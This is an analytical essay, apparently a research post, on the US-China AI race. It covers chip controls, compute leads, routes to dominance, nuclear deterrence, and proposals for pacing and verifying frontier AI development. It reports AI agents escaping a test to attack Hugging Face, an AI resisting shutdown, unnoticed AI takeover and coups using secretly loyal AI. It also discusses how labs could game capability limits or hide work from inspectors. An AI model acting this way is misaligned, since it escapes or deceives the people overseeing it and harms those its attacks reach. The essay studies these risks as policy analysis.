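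Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls, and that Beijing wanted self-reliance in chips long before 2022. Beijing's reluctance to accept H200s supports his argument, because it suggests that China would favor its own chips even if Washington sold it more. But Beijing may be reluctant because Washington has cut off supplies before.

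Export controls on chips create customers for Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them. Feith complains that China still buys huge amounts of equipment from Japanese and Dutch companies, and from American companies that ship from abroad. If both sides are right about the points they emphasize, strict limits on chips and loose limits on equipment are the combination most likely to help Huawei. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would press allies to adopt the American limits on equipment.

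Rhodium has estimated how large the American advantage in compute would be in 2030 under two policies. Under the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces strict limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
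|---|---|---|
| Regulated access to American chips | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, strict controls leave the United States further ahead whether that production grows quickly or slowly. But if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly, and regulated access would have kept it slow, the American advantage is 5 times under both policies. American companies would then have given up their Chinese sales without increasing that advantage by 2030.

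The policies would still have different effects before then. Rhodium expects a 12-fold advantage in 2027 under strict controls and a 7-fold advantage under regulated access. Those figures matter most if, as Amodei expects, the critical period falls before 2030.

### When AI does the research

If AI did the research, chips would supply both the researchers and their experiments, so China's larger number of graduates would help it less.

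More chips also let a lab test more ideas at once. Suppose each test uses 1,000 chips for a week and one idea in 40 works. A lab with 80,000 chips for experiments finds two improvements a week, while a lab with 8,000 finds one every five weeks.

Ten times as many successful tests wouldn't make progress ten times as fast, since some of the work would overlap. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, a lab with ten times as much compute would be about 3.2 times as fast. Whether the American lead grows slowly or quickly could therefore depend on whether IFP or Parrack is right about companies.

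A lab's progress also depends on how much of its compute it uses for research. Suppose an American lab had 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese rival and used half of it for research, while the rival used a fifth. The American lab would have almost nine times as much research compute and would progress about three times as fast. In January, Lin Junyang's team at Alibaba was using most of its compute to serve customers, which left less for research.

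Beijing could reduce the disadvantage by making its labs pool their chips, a possibility Parrack considers. If three Chinese labs of equal size combined their compute, an American lab's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. Washington could try the same, but the leading American labs are rivals, and each would have to share research secrets that give it an edge over the others.

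## Whether being first would bring lasting power

More chips might keep the United States ahead in AI, but that lead would bring power over China only if the United States could turn it into something China couldn't resist or soon copy. Hacking with a better model could have an effect within days of the model being ready, but new weapons and economic growth would take years. Even then, China has nuclear weapons and could still refuse to submit.

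### What counts as decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*). Such an advantage might last only a few months. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) calls its permanent form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy.

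Being much stronger than an opponent often isn't enough to win. *Counter-considerations* points out that the United States failed in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful. The few people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have driven off outsiders with stone-age technology. But these cases mostly show that the stronger side wouldn't accept the deaths or moral wrongs that winning would have required. Armies of machines might reduce both.

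Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that AGI poses five hard problems for national security. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes them as follows:

- **Wonder weapons.** A country might suddenly gain a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AI might change the balance of power more broadly, for example by making armed forces easier to find or to hide.
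- **Empowered nonexperts.** AI might guide amateurs through the steps of making dangerous weapons.
- **Artificial entities.** An AI might act independently and resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** The race might cause a war, even if governments are wrong about what AI can do.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts could give the winner of the race more power, but the other problems could hurt the winner too. Mitre also thinks military history shows that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, and Ding makes a similar argument about economies. A few months' lead would therefore matter most if it produced a wonder weapon.

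### Five routes and their delays

People who expect AI to bring dominance have proposed several ways it might do so. The delays below are rough judgments, since nobody has tried most of these with AI far more capable than today's.

| Route | How better AI would bring power | Delay after the model is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Many copies of a model find and exploit flaws in a rival's networks | Days or weeks |
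| Military planning | AI combines data from sensors and chooses targets faster than people can | Months or years |
| New weapons | AI designs weapons that a rival can't counter | Years |
| Economic growth | AI and robots build more AI and robots | Years or decades |
| Persuasion | AI runs propaganda campaigns that change a rival's politics | Weeks to reach people, but unknown to change a country |

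The evidence is strongest for **hacking**. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. A nuclear command system is much harder to break into, partly because operators keep much of it disconnected from other networks.

The political scientist James Fearon adds, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that disabling an enemy's communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the enemy's weapons or overthrow its government before the enemy recovered.

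Defenders can use AI too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes tests of using frontier models to defend government networks. If rivals are only months behind, a country with a lead in hacking has only months to use it, though it could plant hidden access that lasts longer.

**Military planning** with AI could use weapons a country already has. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favor defenders overall, because attackers have to cross open ground where AI can find them. A country that adopts military AI early may also trust it too much, a mistake known as automation bias. Horowitz (2026) expects this to become less common as people gain experience with AI.

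**New weapons** take longer. An AI might come up with a better drone swarm, but a country would still have to build factories and train its forces. Adopting drones early helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine stop Russian advances, but it hasn't made either country dominant.

China's manufacturing could shorten an American lead in weapons. Suppose the United States gets a new drone design a year before China and builds 10,000 drones a month. If China then builds 50,000 a month, it will have as many drones as the United States after three months. China leads in industrial robots, so it might well have more manufacturing capacity, unless AI helped the United States build factories much faster.

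**Persuasion** is the most speculative route. Fearon calls it "fanciful" that AI could persuade most of a population to believe whatever its owner wanted. He notes that social media has mostly increased division and distrust, and he expects AI propaganda to do the same. This could weaken a rival without giving anyone control of it. He admits he would have no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but he thinks this is unlikely.

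### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson explores this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative.

Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output, so a larger economy would grow faster. In his simplest model, an economy of size *Y* grows at the rate *kY*, where *k* is a constant. If it starts at *Y*₀, its size after *t* years is

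*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

Suppose a leading country starts with 60% of the world economy and grows by 6% a year, while the others together have 40% and grow by 4%. With the whole economy set at 100 and *k* at 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
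| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula breaks down two months later, when the leader's output becomes infinite, but the leader could already be overwhelmingly larger by then.

The United States has about 25% of the world economy. If all other countries traded as a single bloc, the same formula would shrink the American share to 10% in ten years. A country therefore needs more than half of the world economy before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that level through its lead in AI. He notes that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (If the ratio of the American economy to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already have more than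 half.

Under more modest forecasts, dominance would take decades, if it came at all. In a RAND model of 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If the United States gained all of that and grew 6.8% a year while everyone else grew 3%, its share of world output would be about 41% after 20 years. Forecasts vary enormously, as AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* shows. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

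Even a country with more than half of the world economy would need other countries, since none can make advanced chips alone. Davidson thinks such a country could accept a temporary loss of output to stop relying on them, especially if its economy were doubling every year or faster.

Davidson finds the risk of other countries copying the technology a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would make a lot of money by advising, say, German factories on how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks allied countries might make that effort against authoritarian ones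 by extending today's controls on chips.

China could follow the same route, particularly if superintelligence required a lot of construction and manufacturing. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation could do it with a head start of years, or perhaps months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. That is a big assumption, because rivals that saw themselves falling behind might do either. Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis.

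An economic lead might still be temporary, because followers could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country with 90% of the world economy claimed 90% of the remaining solar energy, others couldn't catch up just by copying its technology. This would require machines far more advanced than today's, and rivals would have to let the leader take that much.

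### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Fearon argues that even enormous economic growth wouldn't let an AI leader conquer a nuclear-armed rival. His example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

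To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would need either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 13%, and on average two survive. To raise that chance to 90%, the attack would need to be about 99.95% reliable against each weapon. The odds would be better if a single breakthrough, such as a way to find every submarine, exposed many weapons at once. But the attacker couldn't rehearse the whole operation, so it would have trouble knowing how likely it was to succeed.

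Fearon lists many possible countermeasures. A country could build decoys, move its launchers around or disconnect its command systems more thoroughly from other networks. It could keep missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. Missile defenses wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can avoid missile defenses.

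Pimpale (2026) argues the opposite in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large enough lead in AI could undermine the threat of retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment also think the crucial question is whether a country's rivals could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. They told Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast *80,000 Hours* that as long as rivals can, AI can give a country only limited dominance.

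Fearon's case seems stronger against a sudden victory than against a long period of rapid AI progress. Many countermeasures, like new weapons, need factories and years of work, so a rival behind in AI might not finish them in time, though it could disperse its weapons or disconnect its computers much sooner. Fearon also accepts that attempts to restore deterrence could be dangerous. Horowitz thinks nuclear powers that trust their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in ways that could make a crisis escalate at machine speed.

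Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion of China or the United States, but they can't stop either from losing markets and influence. The country that leads in AI could still gain a lot of power over countries without nuclear weapons, or win a dispute over territory that its rival didn't consider vital.

### The American nuclear monopoly

For four years from August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner refers to the start of the atomic era when he predicts in Situational Awareness that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it.

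America's nuclear monopoly didn't bring that kind of dominance. The bomb helped end the war with Japan and helped reassure Western Europe after most American soldiers had gone home. But the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. In August 1949 it tested its own bomb, built with the help of stolen American designs.

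The monopoly achieved so little partly because the United States had few bombs, about 9 in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group post on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Nobody can settle that argument, but American leaders also had moral and practical reasons not to try, and a government with such reasons may refuse to gamble on world domination even if the odds are good.

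A lead in AI could be more powerful in some ways than the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. Unlike atomic bombs, AI can help build better AI, and a country can copy software much faster than it could make plutonium. But China can already strike American cities with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do during the monopoly. Recent estimates also put Chinese models only months behind American ones, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to test its first bomb after the United States did. And private companies own the leading AI models, while the US government owned its bombs.

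### Who would hold the power

If an American company builds superintelligence first, the US government might not control it. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, thinks Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control and use such an AI effectively. Such doubt would give them less reason to fear an American victory. He describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled than America's.

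A company might try to keep the power for itself. Davidson imagines one that briefly has a monopoly on frontier AI and buys $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital. If that capital doubled every month, it would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates the rest of the world has. If it doubled every year, as he estimates it would just after AGI, the same growth would take nine years. He thinks the company would be unlikely to succeed, but he has since come to see faster doubling as more plausible because the AI would already have gone through a software intelligence explosion. The government would also have strong reasons to step in. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion that an economically dominant company would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone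 else's.

A small group could instead take over a government. Fearon cites research by Davidson and two colleagues on "AI-enabled coups", in which company leaders, heads of state or military officers use AI systems that are secretly loyal to them. A country run by such a group might also be better than a democracy at outgrowing other countries, because its rulers could block profitable exports over the objections of companies and voters. The kind of government most able to turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance may therefore be one that few Americans would want to win.

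The AI itself might end up with the power if people lost control of it. *Counter-considerations* argues that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization but not be reliable enough to give any country the victory it wanted. People might not recognize an AI takeover while it was happening. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the reading group that it could look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

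## Whether the two countries could slow down together and check it

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to contact each other when something goes wrong with it, but they haven't agreed to slow down. If they did, inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing a very large training run, but automated research, which matters most for self-improvement, is much easier to hide. If American labs slowed down alone, they could delay their work by about the length of their lead before China caught up, or by longer if Chinese labs depend heavily on American models.

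### Proposals from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments don't have such tools now.

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic borrowed the letter's title for *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gives two reasons for wanting to slow down. He thinks AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors. The July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

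Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show how AI goes wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

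1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, since some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult.
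3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. Amodei still opposes a general pause, and he wants to keep export controls while talking to China.

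A rule requiring such a wait would slow a company most when self-improvement was strongest. Suppose a lab could do research three times as fast with a new model as with its old one. During a 90-day wait, it would do only the work it could have done in 30 days with the new model, so it would lose 60 days. If the new model made research only 25% faster, the lab would lose 18 days.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a different kind of limit. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

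Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Evaluators could measure perplexity on secret text in an afternoon. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects a limit on perplexity to push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A lab could use that to make a model much better at hacking or research without making it any better at predicting text.

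### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who favors light regulation, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that companies were shaping the rules to benefit themselves. A large company can pay for auditors and wait months more easily than a start-up can, and a slower race suits whoever is ahead.

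The timing of Anthropic's warnings has added to the suspicion. Scientific American pointed out that the company had earlier called for a pause days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote at the time that the big AI companies were all jumping on the self-improvement "hype train".

Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite such accusations. He adds in the November essay that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though this is his own account and he has an interest in it. Axios reports that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed his September call. Their support makes it unlikely that the plan favors Anthropic alone, but they run frontier labs too, so rules that protected established companies would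 benefit all of them.

The charge of protecting incumbents fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. A wait before using a much stronger model hurts the leader most and helps its rivals catch up, so it would do little to protect an incumbent. Expensive audits would do more, if small developers also had to pay for them.

The White House has so far chosen promises over law. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

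The accord could still help with verification. Amodei thinks it recommends steps similar to using embedded evaluators, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord binding. But audits and board oversight affect how carefully a company builds AI, and a company can satisfy its auditors without slowing down.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

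Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Only the September meeting produced an AI agreement that appears in both governments' records.

| Meeting | In the official records | What officials said or media reported |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The American fact sheet doesn't mention AI | Trump said he and Xi had talked about possibly cooperating on guardrails |
| Washington, September | Both governments list an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" |
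| Shenzhen, November | China's account has Xi calling for coordination on AI safety, but no AI agreement | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, and one outlet reported "minimum guardrails" |

The White House's record of the May meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths. Trump's remark about guardrails against biological, nuclear, cyber and other risks appears in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for the America First Policy Institute. Salvador called the talks a major step toward agreements, but Trump had said only that the two countries might work together.

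The September agreement is the seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two countries would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical, but it sets the next exchange "by" November and refers to super intelligence throughout, where the Chinese text refers to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence".

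The channel could be valuable in an emergency. If American agents escaped a test and attacked Chinese servers, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that the attack was an accident before Beijing retaliated. But neither text defines an incident or requires either country to report one, and the channel doesn't limit what anyone builds. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before the first agreement limiting the two countries' nuclear missiles.

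The November results are less certain. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report republished by China Military, Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The report includes an agreement to draw up an action plan for overall relations, but doesn't mention the AI dialogue or military decisions. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) cites a Chinese foreign ministry account in which Trump also calls for cooperation on super intelligence, again without a specific mechanism.

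The claim about military decisions comes from a CNBC interview with Bessent, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). At first he said people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later he said only that no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the order to start a campaign. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

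BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the other November claim, that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. An agreement to limit superintelligence would have to define it. Even a firm rule about military decisions would not limit self-improvement, because an AI could design its successor without involving people or weapons.

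At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though EconoTimes reports that he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. His opposition to global rules leaves room for a deal between the two countries alone. But Bessent, in the same CNBC interview, called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which suggests that the administration would be reluctant to risk that lead.

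Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks it is much easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

### What inspectors could check

The most demanding proposal, from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is for a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research. It would halt dangerous advances, rather than just pace them, until AI development could proceed safely. People could keep using today's safe AI in the meantime. Verification is a key part of the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

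Checking a joint slowdown would naturally start with chips, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Inspectors could register each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner had declared. Chips already in use would be harder to trace. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China through 2025 is large enough to fill 13 hidden clusters of 100,000 H100s each. Beijing would also have to let inspectors into the factories that make Huawei's chips.

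Electricity use can reveal a large cluster. If each H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 of them need 140 megawatts. A site that size has a substation and cooling equipment visible to satellites. National electricity statistics wouldn't reveal it, since 140 megawatts is about 0.004% of China's generating capacity. A meter at the site would show that the chips were running, but not what they were computing.

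To find out whether a data center is training a model or serving customers, inspectors would have to go inside. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results, which requires very fast connections. Serving customers takes much smaller groups of chips. Inspectors could therefore examine the wiring, or require operators to keep groups of chips separate. They could also have a lab save copies of a model during training, then rerun a short stretch of the training to confirm that the chips had done the declared work.

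Embedded evaluators could check things that equipment can't detect, such as which model a lab's researchers are using. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any commitment on pacing, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work as embedded evaluators. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organizations, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

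These arrangements were designed for companies that invite evaluators in. An agreement between the countries would require China to admit similar teams and the United States to accept Chinese or neutral evaluators in American labs. Each side would suspect the other's evaluators of spying, with some reason, because someone who can see how a lab trains its models can also learn how to copy them.

### Why automated research is harder to check

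A large training run has to use many chips or take a long time. Suppose a run requires 10²⁶ calculations and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones per second. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days. At a hidden site with 5,000 chips, it would take about 19 months, and the model might be out of date before it was ready.

Research can be split into small tests. In the earlier example, each test used 1,000 chips for a week and one idea in 40 worked. At that rate, researchers at the hidden site would find an improvement about every eight weeks while using only 7 megawatts. A lab could also spread the tests over several sites.

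The lab might be able to run the research in a declared data center without hiding anything, because an AI agent writing code for the next model uses the same chips in much the same way as one writing code for a customer. A successful idea may also fit on a page, so someone could take it to another site and use it in a training run that the agreement allowed. Inspectors there would see a legal run that produced an unusually good model.

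To check a limit on full self-improvement, inspectors would also have to judge how much people were contributing. A lab could employ someone to approve every decision its AI made, and the records would show human involvement even if that person didn't understand or change any of the decisions.

A limit on the pace of progress would be difficult to enforce even in a cooperative lab. After METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, its estimates of the speedup still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. If an agreement had capped the speedup at 1.5, evaluators couldn't have told from those results whether Anthropic was complying. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would be easier to check. Evaluators could see from the logs when researchers began using a new model, although a government determined to cheat could forge the logs.

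Inspectors can catch a violation only if they recognize it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 50 large data centers, one of which is being used to break the agreement, and inspectors visit five at random each month. They have a 47% chance of visiting that site within six months. If they would always recognize a forbidden training run, they also have a 47% chance of catching it. If they would recognize automated research on only one visit in four, their chance of catching it falls to 14%.

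### Who would need to catch cheating sooner

Suppose both countries normally progress at the same speed, China is six months behind, and they agree to halve their pace. The gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 12 months instead of six to reach the current American level, so the American lead in time doubles.

This makes Amodei's third step hard for Beijing to accept, since he would also keep the export controls. The race would be safer, but China would stay behind for longer. Chinese negotiators would probably ask for something in return, and their companies' greatest shortage is of chips.

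The two countries would also face different risks from cheating. If China secretly went back to full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month and catch up after a year, so Washington would have that long to find out. China would have no such margin, because if American labs cheated, their lead would start growing at once.

China therefore needs stricter checks on the United States than the United States needs on China, at least while the American lead lasts. American labs are also probably easier to watch. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of their work, and some of the companies already have outside evaluators working inside them.

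### If only American labs slowed down

In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argued that debates about an American slowdown should focus on how large the gap with China would become if American labs slowed down. Most arguments start instead from how many months China is behind now. Part of China's progress comes from copying or using American models, so that part would also slow if those models improved more slowly.

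A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Let *p* be the American pace as a fraction of normal, and let *h* be the share of China's progress that is homegrown. If the rest of China's progress slows in line with America's, China's pace is *h* + (1 − *h*)*p*, and each month the gap shrinks by

*h* + (1 − *h*)*p* − *p* = *h*(1 − *p*).

Since 1 − *p* is the progress American labs give up each month, every month of progress they give up shortens their lead by *h* months. With a six-month lead, they could give up six months of progress before China caught up if all of China's progress were homegrown, and ten months if 60% of it were.

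The next table applies this to Amodei's waits and to larger slowdowns. It assumes that American labs normally produce a new generation of models every six months and that a wait delays each generation by the wait's full length.

| American policy | American pace | Time until China catches up, all progress homegrown | 60% homegrown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 93% | 83 months | 139 months |
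| 60-day wait | 75% | 24 months | 40 months |
| 90-day wait | 67% | 18 months | 30 months |
| Half pace | 50% | 12 months | 20 months |
| Complete stop | 0% | 6 months | 10 months |

The waits would slow labs less than the table suggests, because labs would keep working with their older models. American labs could therefore probably keep up a 60- or 90-day wait for a year or more without losing their lead, even if China didn't cooperate. But Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, American labs could give up a year of progress and stay ahead only if less than half of China's progress were homegrown, or less than a quarter if they gave up two years.

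Nobody has measured *h*, the homegrown share of the follower's progress. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a six-month lead lasts 12 months after the leader stops, which implies that *h* averages one half. The true American lead may be longer than six months because some American models are unreleased. If the lead were nine months and *h* were 60%, American developers could stop for 15 months before losing it.

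The model is too favorable to the United States in one respect, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models for some time after American progress slowed. If that kept China at full speed for the first six months, a half-pace slowdown would use up the lead in 16 months rather than 20. Chinese progress might also speed up once Chinese AI was doing more of the research, and the last months of the lead would then disappear faster than the first.

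Stopping distillation and hidden access would help the United States much more. If China kept only the 60% of its progress that is homegrown, American labs running at half pace would take 60 months to lose their lead. If only 40% were homegrown, they could run at half pace and still pull further ahead. This is the best argument for combining a slowdown with better security, though Chinese labs would surely put more effort into their own research once copying stopped working.

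If the United States slowed down alone, the world's most advanced AI would still improve more slowly for as long as American labs stayed ahead, giving safety researchers everywhere more time. Once China caught up, its labs would set the pace, and some of them have been counting on American companies to solve the hard safety problems.

Washington could limit that danger by making the slowdown conditional, for example by letting American labs return to full speed if their lead fell to three months. If they started with a six-month lead and 60% of Chinese progress was homegrown, they could give up five months of progress before reaching that point. But government testers can measure only the models they can get, so a Chinese lab that kept its best model secret could come within three months of the American labs without Washington knowing.
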